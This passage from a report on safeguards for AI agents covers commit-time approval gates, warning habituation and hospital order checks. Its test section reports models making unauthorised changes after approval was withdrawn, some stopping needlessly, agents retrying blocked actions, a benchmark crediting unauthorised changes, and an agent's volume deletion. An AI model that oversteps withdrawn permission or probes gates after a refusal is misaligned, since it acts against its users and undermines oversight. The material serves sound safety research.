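Santos-Grueiro's answer is a gate called CommitGate, which checks the approval at the moment of commit. Suppose a manager has approved a refund of €80 for order 841, and the order record was at version 7 at the time. CommitGate collects signed statements from the systems responsible for each fact:

- **Authority:** The approval system confirms that the manager's approval is still valid.
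- **Current state:** The order system confirms that the record is still at version 7. If a colleague has already refunded the customer, it will be at version 8.
- **Exact effect:** The request matches the approved order, action and amount. A refund of €800, or one for order 814, fails.

The company can add further conditions, such as that the warehouse has confirmed the goods' return and that nobody has cancelled the agent's task.

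CommitGate requires all the statements to come from the same approval. Suppose the order changes to version 8, and a second manager approves the refund for that version but then withdraws the approval. A gate that checked each fact separately would find a valid approval from the first manager and a statement with the current version from the second. Both are genuine, but no valid approval covers version 8. CommitGate refuses the refund because the statements come from different approvals.

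The last check and the refund have to happen as one indivisible operation, or the manager could withdraw the approval in the milliseconds between them. This is simple when one database holds both the approval and the refund. When two services hold them, the approval service issues a single-use reservation that covers only this refund and expires after a set time. The payment service uses up the reservation as it pays. If the manager withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the refund can still go through until the reservation expires.

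Santos-Grueiro compared four methods on three small test systems. Each method faced 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised actions, and all four completed every authorised one. With no gate, all 12 unauthorised actions went through. Checking the target again just before the action still let nine through. CommitGate blocked all 12, and so did systems that made the same checks themselves. The benefit therefore comes from what is checked and when, rather than from CommitGate in particular.

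In another test with LangChain, five models chose their own tools and attempted 131 changes. The gate allowed the 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69. In separate timing tests, an operation lasted roughly 50 milliseconds, and the first round of checks took about 5 of them. On average, CommitGate was less than a millisecond slower than a simpler program that applied the same policy to the same evidence.

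Contention was a bigger problem. When 16 programs tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again because its change had made their version numbers out of date.

### Safe actions that a version check blocks

Many changes to a record don't affect whether an action is safe. If someone adds a note to order 841, its version changes from 7 to 8, but the customer is still due the refund. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often a version check blocks an action because of a harmless change like this.

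The trials used 16 operations on a database, such as deleting a file, granting access or releasing a data set. While each operation was under way, another program changed something. For each method, the change was harmless in 1,600 trials and made the operation unsafe in another 1,600.

| Check at commit | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unsafe operations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
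| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 0% |
| Has this record changed? | 80% | 0% |
| Do the required conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% |

The last method, the condition check, confirms the facts that make the operation safe. Before it releases a data set, for example, the database has to confirm that the data set has passed validation and that nobody has released it yet. This took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, compared with 0.10 milliseconds for the version check. In a busier test, 16 programs kept changing records, and 70% of their changes were harmless. In that test, 77.8% of attempts ended safely with the condition check, compared with 33.5% with the version check.

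The main drawback of the condition check is that someone has to list the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that weren't on the list, such as an expired approval, and the condition check missed all five in every trial. The version check caught the three that changed the record itself, but missed the other two because the change was in a different table.

Adding the missing condition doesn't always fix this. In one of these cases, an agent deletes a file just as another program starts to depend on it. An added check for such dependencies worked when the dependency already existed. But when both programs acted at the same time, the database still deleted the file in all 100 trials, because the check read the data before the dependency appeared. Making both programs lock the file's record first stopped all the unsafe deletions and added about 0.2 milliseconds.

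The gate also has to track the version number itself. In tests where it relied on the number in the model's request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong number in 44% of its requests, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

A version check suits an action that is rare, easy to repeat and hard to describe completely. For a busy system with well-understood rules, checking the conditions works better. A developer can also combine the two by checking the version of only the few fields that matter.

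### Leaving restraint to the model

These gates would be less necessary if models reliably checked before acting and stopped when they lost permission. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 office and software tasks. The instructions allowed the model to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. In some runs the model received no signal, in others it received a notice about the change, and in others it had a tool for looking up the current status.

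| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The figures are counts of runs in which the model completed the task with an unauthorised change. Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safety filter blocked some requests.

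The three strongest models nearly always obeyed a notice, so they understood the rule, but they often failed to look for a change. GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in only 12. Without a signal, a model couldn't have known about some of the changes. But in 14 of the 36 runs, its ordinary tools would have revealed the change, and GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorised change in eight of these runs and Sonnet in nine.

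When a model can't check for itself, caution can also make it stop unnecessarily. In a simpler test, the models saw a record with or without a warning that it was no longer valid, and had to go ahead or stop. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in only 4 of 215 cases with a warning, but also stopped in all 54 cases without one. Sonnet stopped in every case with a warning and in 32 of the 54 without. Qwen went ahead nearly every time.

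Ordinary success scores can miss these errors. On three tasks from τ-bench, a customer service test, someone withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. Without a gate, four of the five models made the change anyway in all three runs, and the official scoring program gave them full marks because it checked only the final database state.

How a model responds to a blocked action still matters, because an agent that keeps retrying has more chances to find a gap in the gate. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models after a gate had blocked an unsafe action. The models tried again in 48% of cases when the gate's message said only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record. They tried again in 1.6% of cases when the message named the failed condition and gave the current value.

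An agent can also switch to a safe alternative after a refusal. In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet and Fable tried to publish software after losing permission. The instructions named a test site where they could publish instead. After CommitGate refused the first attempt, they used the test site in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. With a gate that checked only the software and its destination, all 12 unauthorised versions went live.

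### Limits of staged failures

In all these tests, the researchers decided what would go wrong and how often. Such tests are good for checking whether a gate works as designed, but they don't show how much harm it would prevent in use. Suppose a company's agents prepare 10,000 emails a month. If 1% of the tasks fail after the agent has requested the email, a gate like Atomix would stop about 100 wrong emails a month. If only one task in 10,000 fails this way, it would stop about one, and the company might reasonably prefer a simpler system.

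The same people also often wrote the gate's rules and the rules for judging the result, so a condition they didn't think of would be missing from both. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that in the main test of the models, the gate could not have allowed an unauthorised change, because the gate and the scoring program applied the same rule. Zheng and colleagues wrote separate requirements for scoring, but for the same 16 operations.

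Most of the staged failures are also events a computer can recognise, such as a timeout, a withdrawn approval or a changed record. The PocketOS deletion involved no such event, since the agent's command worked and no other program had interfered. Atomix would have held the deletion until the rest of the task was complete and then released it. CommitGate would have refused it if the company required a separate approval for each deletion, but not if a general permission covered every volume in the account. A condition check would have blocked it only if someone had written a rule such as "never delete a volume that customers are using".

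All of these gates also work only on requests that pass through them. A gate on the agent's usual deletion tool, for example, would not have intercepted the PocketOS request, which went directly to Railway.

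## Experiments on habituation to repeated prompts

An approval gate works only if the person responding still pays attention. At the rate Waghmare and Sufi counted, someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would see about 16 approval prompts, nearly all for harmless actions. Researchers have studied how such repetition affects people, mostly with security warnings on computers and phones.

### How habituation works

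Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a theory from 1970, in which people form a mental model of a warning the first time they see it. When a similar warning appears, the brain automatically compares it with the model. If the two match, people pay less attention and rely on what they remember, without deciding to ignore the warning.

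According to the theory, people should pay attention again if a warning looks different from their mental model of it. A break from seeing the warning should also help because the mental model fades over time, although it is unlikely to disappear in a single day.

Habituation differs from fatigue in that a habituated person still reacts to something new, while a tired person responds less to everything. It also differs from the "crying wolf" effect, in which people ignore a warning because the danger never materialises. Changing a prompt's appearance may counter habituation, but it would probably do little for people who have concluded that the prompts are false alarms.

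### Five days of brain scans

Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people at the same time each day for five days. In each session, the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe the warnings were. Forty different warnings each appeared four times a day. Half always looked the same, while the other half appeared with a symbol, on a red background, with a jiggling animation or with a zoom effect. The remaining images showed ordinary software, and some were new each day so the researchers could separate habituation from tiredness.

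Activity in the brain regions that process images fell as the warnings were repeated. Eye tracking showed that participants' gaze paused on each warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth.

Sleep and time away only partly reversed the decline. The study's estimates imply that the number of gaze pauses fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or about 0.76 between the first and fourth viewings in a session. By the next day it had recovered by 0.37, roughly half of the loss. The brain scans showed significant recovery on most days, but not on the fifth.

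Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly, but it didn't recover any better overnight. These measurements don't show whether people made worse decisions, since someone may recognise a familiar warning at a glance and still respond correctly.

### Three weeks of app warnings

To measure decisions, Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and told students that somebody else ran it. The students had to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. 134 students started, and the analysis includes the 102 who took part on at least seven days.

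Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. The students were told to reject any app that wanted to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on these rules and knew they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

The 102 students saw 7,248 warnings in total, just under five per student per day, and 2,695 of these listed a forbidden permission. The warning always looked the same for 55 students. For the other 47, it switched among 16 designs, half of them animated.

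Students with the fixed warning refused 87% of the risky apps at the start but only 55% after three weeks. With the changing warning, refusals fell from 87% to 76%.

The study's statistical model shows how a small effect adds up. For the fixed warning, and leaving out the effect of rest, it is

log odds of refusal = 2.08 − 0.027 × number of warnings already seen

The odds of refusal start at e^2.08, or about 8 to 1, which is a refusal rate of 89%. After three weeks, when a student had seen about 71 warnings, the odds are e^0.16, or about 1.2 to 1, and the refusal rate is 54%. With the changing warning, the log-odds of refusal fell by 0.012 per warning instead of 0.027. A developer who sees 16 prompts a day would reach 71 within a working week, but people may habituate at a different rate when prompts come closer together.

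Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so some may have stopped believing the warnings (the crying wolf effect). Vance and colleagues point out that installing was harmless in both groups, yet the group with changing warnings stayed much more careful, which is good evidence that a warning's appearance matters. The crying wolf effect could still explain some of the decline in both groups. It could also affect an agent's user, because approving a prompt nearly always turns out fine.

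### Delays, swipes and typing

A designer can also disable the approve button until the person has had time to read. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested several ways of doing this. One design moved a yellow highlight from the button to the important text and kept the button disabled for five seconds. Others required people to swipe the mouse across the text or type it out. For comparison, it also tested yellow text on a black background, which attracted attention without slowing anyone down. People could always cancel immediately.

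In the first two experiments, participants believed they were reviewing online games, and each saw only one prompt. In one experiment, a game required an installation from either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft", and 2,277 people reached the prompt. In the other, a game requested access to either a website cookie or every file on the computer, and 573 people reached the prompt.

| Prompt | Installed genuine software | Installed fake software | Allowed the cookie | Allowed access to all files |
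|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 61% | 57% | 51% |
| Yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 62% | 38% |
| Highlight and five-second delay | 60% | 31% | 36% | 27% |
| Typing | 60% | 32% | 23% | 7% |

With the ordinary prompt, people installed the fake software almost as often as the genuine version. The delay and the typing requirement roughly halved the fake installations and barely affected the genuine ones.

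The results for file access were less encouraging. Typing nearly eliminated the dangerous approvals but also led people to refuse 77% of the harmless requests. A ten-second delay reduced approvals to 19% for the dangerous request and 24% for the harmless one, which suggests that many people gave up. Most groups in this experiment had fewer than 40 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Noticing a problem didn't always stop people either. Of the 31 people who installed the fake software after typing its publisher's name, 23 later picked the misspelled name from a list. In pilot tests, people who saw the errors and installed it anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

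### Which designs still work after repetition

The third experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested the designs after many repetitions. Its 872 participants had five minutes to dismiss as many prompts as they could by clicking "Yes". A status line in each prompt showed how many they had dismissed, so they had no reason to read it. After two and a half minutes, the line in most groups changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. The researchers measured how many people did so the first time the instruction appeared.

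| Prompt | Responded the first time | Median prompts seen before the change | Seconds on first prompt | Seconds on last prompt before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14% | 54 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary, stopped after 22 | 13% | 22 | 10.7 | 1.1 |
| Yellow on black | 15% | 50 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Highlight and delay | 59% | 15 | 14.8 | 7.5 |
| Highlight and gradual appearance of the text | 56% | 15 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
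| Highlight and swipe | 43% | 18 | 29.7 | 4.5 |
| Swipe | 58% | 17 | 37.0 | 5.1 |
| Typing | 73% | 6 | 57.9 | 15.9 |

The paper's abstract describes a two- to threefold improvement, but the designs that slowed people down did three to five times as well as the ordinary prompt. Yellow text on black, which had worked on people who saw it once, was no better than the ordinary prompt after 50 repetitions. A test that shows each person a single prompt can therefore favour a design that soon stops working.

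The slower designs had an advantage because people using them saw fewer prompts before the change. To make the comparison fairer, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues stopped one ordinary-prompt group after 22 repetitions, and that group did no better. But the typing group had seen a median of only six prompts, so its 73% may partly reflect less habituation. The researchers also suggest that annoyance with the disabled "Yes" button may have led some people to try "No".

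### How quickly people stop noticing

A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), varied how many prompts people saw before the text changed. With the ordinary prompt, more repetition caused the share of people who responded to the change to fall to about a third. Repetition caused no decline with the two designs that made people interact with the text.

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated part of this experiment with the original software. The percentages below come from their counts and the 2014 counts they quote.

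| Share who responded the first time | After 1 prompt | After 3 prompts | After 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2014 | 47% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, 2019 | 28% | 22% | 15% |
| Swipe, 2014 | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Swipe, 2019 | 55% | 44% | 37% |

The swipe seemed immune to habituation in the 2014 study but not in the 2019 study. It still helped in both. After 20 prompts, about two and a half times as many people responded with the swipe as with the ordinary prompt.

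Habituation is only part of the problem. In both years, more than half of the people with an ordinary prompt missed the change after only one earlier prompt. They were working quickly and had little reason to read the text.

Busse and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with money at stake. Its 1,236 participants decided whether to open messages, and some could earn 2.5 or 10 cents for each message signed by the University of Bonn, up to 50 cents. If they opened one from an unknown signer, they lost everything they had earned so far. The researchers offered everyone the full bonus afterwards. The share of wrong choices was 12 to 14 percentage points lower with a bonus than without.

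It was also 16 points higher among people who began with 20 safe messages than among those who began with one, and the swipe cancelled almost all of this increase. But dangerous messages were also rarer for the people who began with 20, making up about 5% of their later messages, compared with about half for the other group. The increase therefore combines the effects of repetition and rarity, both of which an agent's user faces.

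### Habituation to one prompt can affect another

Repeated notifications can habituate people to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues recruited 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue". Participants also saw a message that seemed to come from the website with the picture. Half saw it after their first picture, before any notifications, and the rest saw it after 14 notifications.

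Two of the messages looked like the score notification. One requested the user's location, and the other requested permission to install a browser extension. Two others looked different and offered to save a program or open a spreadsheet containing macros, which are small programs that can carry malware.

| Message | Looked like the notification | Accepted with no earlier notifications | Accepted after 14 notifications |
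|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| Install extension | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Save program | No | 3% | 3% |
| Open macros | No | 13% | 8% |

These percentages come from the odds in the study's statistical model. The increase for the location request is fairly convincing. The evidence for the extension is weaker because it reaches the usual threshold for significance only in a one-sided test, which checks for increases but not decreases. The two messages that looked different showed no significant change.

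Another group saw a picture of a yellow duck, as a check for fatigue. People responded to the duck about as quickly after 14 notifications as at the start. If they had become tired or careless about everything, their responses to the duck should have changed too.

Similarity may not explain the whole difference between the messages. Participants rarely agreed to save a program even at the start, perhaps because doing so had nothing to do with sorting pictures. Vance and colleagues also note that people may have become more absorbed in the task over time.

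The result is still a reason to avoid using the same dialog box for every agent request. If a coding tool uses the same format to request permission to read a file and to delete a database, users may already be habituated to the deletion prompt the first time they see it. A consistent style makes software easier to learn, but here it could make a rare and dangerous request harder to notice.

### Browser warnings that people heed

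Data from ordinary browsing is more encouraging. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome and found that users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and fraudulent websites, and a quarter of Chrome's. These rates are hard to reconcile with Platt's view that nobody reads a prompt and clicks "No".

People were less careful with SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't establish a verified connection to a website. Users continued past a third of these warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. A badly configured server can trigger the same warning as an attack, and users often can't tell which caused it. They may therefore have learned from frequent false alarms to continue past the warnings.

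*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) tested whether design explained the gap between Chrome and Firefox in how often users continued past warnings. The study randomly assigned Chrome users to one of seven warning designs and recorded 130,754 warnings over ten days. Users continued past 67.9% of Chrome's usual warnings and 56.1% of warnings copied from Firefox. Adding a picture of a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light made little or no difference.

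The copied warning required two clicks to continue, but the extra click stopped very few people, since 98% of those who clicked once clicked again. Some of those who continued had good reasons to, so the 98% isn't a miss rate. But the lower overall figure must come from something else in the design, such as its wording or layout.

A more demanding step had a larger effect. In the real Firefox, a dialog box with more technical information appeared after the two clicks, and 15% of users turned back there. Felt and colleagues suggest that the effect of an extra step may depend on its complexity.

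An extra click can also matter more to people who haven't made up their minds. In a study of cookie banners, Farronato and Fradkin found that hiding options behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards the choices that were easier to reach. Many dismissed the banner without choosing anything, which left the default setting in place. This is a reason for an agent's prompt to treat closing the box as a refusal.

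Felt and colleagues found no sign of habituation over the ten days. People who saw the warning repeatedly were no more likely to continue. They acknowledge that ten days may have been too short for the novelty of the copied design to wear off. The students in the app store experiment saw a warning nearly five times a day for three weeks.

### Fewer prompts

Another way to limit habituation is to interrupt people less often. According to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*, Akhawe and Felt recommended limiting the number of alerts. Google later tried this with websites' permission requests in Chrome. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) reports that a "quieter" prompt reduced unwanted interruptions and only marginally affected how often people granted permission. Many of the interruptions had apparently made little difference to people's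 decisions.

Software can also remember an earlier answer. According to *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016), repeating a false SSL warning makes people trust the browser less, but if the browser remembers their answer forever, one mistake becomes permanent. At the time, eight major browsers followed four different policies. An agent that stores approvals faces the same choice, and a remembered mistake does more harm if the approval covers deletions.

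### From security warnings to agent prompts

Most participants in these experiments either judged a single unfamiliar warning or dismissed a long series of meaningless ones. An agent's user has to judge a stream of technical commands, most of them harmless, so the results may not carry over exactly.

The findings about attention seem the most likely to apply to AI agents' prompts. People look less at a prompt they have seen many times, whether it concerns an app or a command, and a delay or a required action can slow down automatic clicking. A study of agent prompts with 1,053 testers is closer to the real task of approving an agent's actions.

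The findings about correct decisions are harder to apply. Students in the app store experiment knew which four permissions to refuse, and in the repeated-prompt experiments, the changed text specified which button to press. A user who carefully reads a command to delete a volume may still not know whether customers depend on it. Browser warnings use much plainer language than most commands, yet *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) notes that earlier research suggests many people don't understand them.

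Typing a name helps only if the person knows the correct name. Hospitals have tested a related step in which staff re-enter a patient's identity before placing an order.

The time lost to a slower prompt also depends on how often it appears. At the speeds people reached after practice, 16 prompts a day would take about 17 seconds with the ordinary design, two minutes with the highlight and delay, and just over four minutes with typing. At 200 prompts a day, typing would take about 53 minutes, and many users would probably look for a way to switch it off. If the tool required typing only for the two or three irreversible actions among those 200, the typing would take less than a minute a day.

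## Hospital trials of confirmations, hard stops and double checks

Clinicians order drugs, scans and tests by computer many times a day. Nearly all the orders are correct, but a wrong one can kill a patient. Someone who approves an agent's actions faces a similar mix of routine requests and rare dangerous ones. Hospitals have also tested different designs for second steps by randomly assigning them to trained staff during normal work, which few other workplaces have done.

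### Finding orders for the wrong patient

A clinician with the wrong record open can place a sensible order for the wrong patient, much as an operator can correctly switch breaker 14 when the crew needed breaker 41. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, voluntary reports once suggested that the average hospital had nine wrong-patient orders a year.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, describe a better way to count them. Their "retract-and-reorder" tool searches a hospital's records for a particular sequence:

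1. A clinician places an order for one patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within 10 minutes.
3. Within the next 10 minutes, the clinician places the same order for a different patient.

Researchers telephoned clinicians soon after such events and confirmed that 170 of 223 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. Using the tool, they estimated that clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or about one in every 1,700 orders. *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) reports that the researchers rated 166 of these errors as life-threatening and 359 as serious.

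The interviews also showed why the errors happened. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) attribute 80.6% of them to interruptions and only 10.6% to clicking on a neighbouring name in a list. A clinician might open a second record to deal with an interruption and then forget to switch back. Most of these errors are therefore slips or lapses of memory, in which the clinician has the right patient in mind but the wrong record open.

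The tool finds only errors that clinicians notice themselves within minutes. Spector and colleagues argue that these near misses have the same causes as errors that reach patients and are up to 100 times as common. They conclude that a trial can collect enough of them to compare designs. The argument is convincing for errors caused by interruptions, but weaker for errors caused by confusing two patients, because the clinician may never notice them.

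### One click compared with retyping

Adelman and colleagues used the tool to compare two identity checks in a randomised trial from December 2010 to June 2011. The trial covered 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. A second group couldn't open the order screen until they had entered the patient's initials, gender and age. The third group had no extra check.

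The single click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98), and retyping reduced them by 40% (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.71). Because these events are so rare, a 40% reduction in the odds means about 40% fewer events.

The true effects may be larger, because about 24% of the events that the tool finds are not wrong-patient orders. If the checks had no effect on these false positives, the share of real errors that remained with retyping would be

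(0.60 − 0.238) ÷ 0.762 = 0.475

Retyping would then have prevented about 52% of the real errors that the tool can detect, and the single click about 21%.

The clinicians averaged 224 ordering sessions each during the trial, far more repetitions than people had in the laboratory typing tests. The benefit of retyping therefore didn't depend only on novelty, although the six-month average could hide a gradual decline.

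A hospital in the Bronx later introduced a similar check in its emergency department. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a prompt for the patient's initials and year of birth. After one wrong answer, the prompt appeared again in case of a typing error, and a second wrong answer blocked the order. Near misses fell 35%, from 6.1 to 4 a week. This is weaker evidence than the trial because the pilot lasted only eight weeks and had no control group. Some clinicians said they noticed the wrong name before they had typed anything.

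The hospital also had software problems. At first, the prompt appeared in every department instead of only the emergency department. During testing, it failed to appear for some orders, and it locked some clinicians out of ordering for a patient for the whole visit. The staff fixed these faults, which show that a new check can miss orders it should catch or block orders it should allow.

### The time cost of an identity check

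Retyping added 6.6 seconds to each session in the randomised trial, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*. In the Bronx, retyping took 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who were used to it.

Five other emergency departments in New York City tried a shorter interruption, making clinicians wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research, reports that wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. Preventing each error took 1.5 hours of physicians' time.

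For a rough comparison, suppose retyping cut the same starting rate of 2.0 errors per 1,000 orders by 40%, and each session contained one order. Retyping would prevent 0.8 errors per 1,000 orders and take 6,600 seconds in total. That is about 2.3 hours per error prevented, or about 1.4 hours at the practised speed of 4.0 seconds.

Clinicians would have caught many of these errors anyway. If near misses are 100 times as common as errors that reach a patient, and the check prevents the same share of both, then 2.3 hours per near miss prevented equals 230 hours per prevented error that would have reached a patient. A hospital may accept that to prevent a fatal drug error, but probably not to prevent an unnecessary blood test.

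Clinicians in the five departments backed out of about 5 in every 1,000 ordering sessions because they had selected the wrong patient, but wrong orders fell by only 0.6 per 1,000. Many of these clinicians would probably have noticed the error without the prompt, so counting cancelled requests can greatly overstate the harm a prompt prevents.

### Making the wrong record easier to notice

A later study, also led by Adelman, tested whether a safeguard can work without requiring clinicians to do anything. *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, a page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes four groups: one saw no photograph of the patient, one saw a photograph in a banner on the screen, one had to click through a pop-up with a photograph, and one had both the banner and the pop-up. All three uses of photographs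 significantly reduced wrong-patient orders. The banner worked about as well as the pop-up, and using both was not significantly better than using the banner alone.

In the earlier trial, retyping did better than clicking on a name, but a display that clinicians recognise at a glance may achieve much of the same benefit without stopping them. The display requires patient photographs, and only about 40% of patients had one on file at the start of the photograph study.

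Clearer patient names can also help. One neonatal unit added the mother's first name to newborns' names, changing "Babygirl Jackson" to "Wendysgirl Jackson", for example. The odds of near-miss wrong-patient orders then fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the unit may have contributed.

Alerts that asked for a different kind of fact were less successful. Lambert tested alerts that asked for a matching diagnosis when a clinician ordered a drug and the record listed no reason for it. After the alerts began, clinicians more often abandoned an unfinished order and placed it for another patient (276 per 100,000 orders, up from 156). But how often they retracted a completed order for the wrong patient did not change significantly. The analysis of retractions included orders that would not have triggered an alert, which could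 have hidden a small effect.

Restricting what clinicians can do may backfire. US guidance from 2016 recommended letting them open only one patient record at a time. A randomised trial with 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders then found that this limit led to no reduction in wrong-patient orders compared with allowing up to four open records. In *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) add that clinicians got around such limits by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally. The revised guidance drops the limit and strongly recommends patient photographs.

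Staff can also complete a check without fulfilling its purpose. Many hospitals require nurses to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband before giving a drug. Weatherford and colleagues note that staff can scan a copy of the wristband away from the bedside, so the computer records a match although nobody has checked the patient.

### A hard stop on a dangerous drug combination

Unlike identity checks, which appear before every order, drug alerts appear only when the software detects a possible danger. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) note in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* that earlier drug interaction alerts had only modest results because few clinicians responded to them.

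Strom also led a trial of a much stronger measure at two academic hospitals in Philadelphia. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause severe bleeding. The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, one group saw a standard warning they could easily override. The other group faced what the researchers called a "nearly hard stop" and couldn't continue without calling the pharmacy.

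| | Standard warning | Nearly hard stop |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 148 | 194 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 20 (13.5%) | 111 (57.2%) |
| Patients with an important treatment delay | None reported | 4 |

The university's ethics review board ended the trial early, after six months. Two patients had waited too long for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. But Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four came to harm.

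The trial mainly measured whether clinicians gave up the order, not whether doing so was right for the patient, so a patient who urgently needed the antibiotic and didn't get it could count as a success. Clinicians gave up 111 of the 194 orders in the hard-stop group. At the standard warning's rate, they would have given up about 26. The hard stop therefore changed about 85 decisions and led to four known delays, or about one for every 21 changes. The trial didn't measure how many bleeds these changes prevented, so it can't show whether the benefit outweighed the delays.

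Four cases are too few to estimate the risk precisely, but they suggest that a hard stop can cause harmful delays that its success rate does not measure. A hard stop on an agent could similarly delay an urgent action, such as deleting a leaked file or switching off a faulty service. The approver needs a way to release such actions quickly enough for the most urgent case.

Hard stops are an extreme form of alert. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' health also reported a benefit. Besides the Philadelphia trial, it mentions one other study with a harmful result, in which infections rose after the introduction of an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery.

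### How often clinicians override drug alerts

In Strom's trial, clinicians went ahead after 86.5% of the standard warnings and 42.8% of the nearly hard stops. In a more recent pilot trial, *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, alerts about blood-thinning drugs led clinicians to change 83 of 243 orders. They left the other 65.8% unchanged, even though the researchers had tested the alerts with users and selected only those based on clear medical consensus.

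An override isn't necessarily an error, since the clinician may know that the patient has already taken both drugs safely. These rates therefore don't measure error, a weakness they share with the approval rates for coding agents. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that too many alerts can lead clinicians to override important ones.

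The pilot trial also showed that when a clinician corrected an order after an alert, the hospital's software saved only the corrected version. The researchers had to change the software to record the original order as well, because otherwise nobody could tell what the alert had prevented.

### Whether a second nurse catches errors

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk drugs before giving them to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse might say, "This is five milligrams, isn't it?", and the second only has to agree. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, warns that a record of a completed check doesn't show which kind took place.

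The evidence that double checks prevent errors is thin. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an early comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs given with a double check and 2.98 with a single check. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the second nurse missed 71% of the errors left by the first (2.12 ÷ 2.98). A second nurse who checked independently and missed one error in ten would have done far better. The difference amounts to one error prevented for about every 1,160 drugs checked, and the researchers doubted that it mattered much for patients.

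*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked double checks to a 30% lower risk of missed antibiotic doses, but it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checks are better than one. Most of the studies in that review hadn't defined an independent check or measured whether nurses carried one out. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* goes further and calls double-checking ineffective as nurses practise it. The evidence supports the review's more cautious conclusion, because studies that didn't establish whether the checks were independent can't show what independent checks would achieve.

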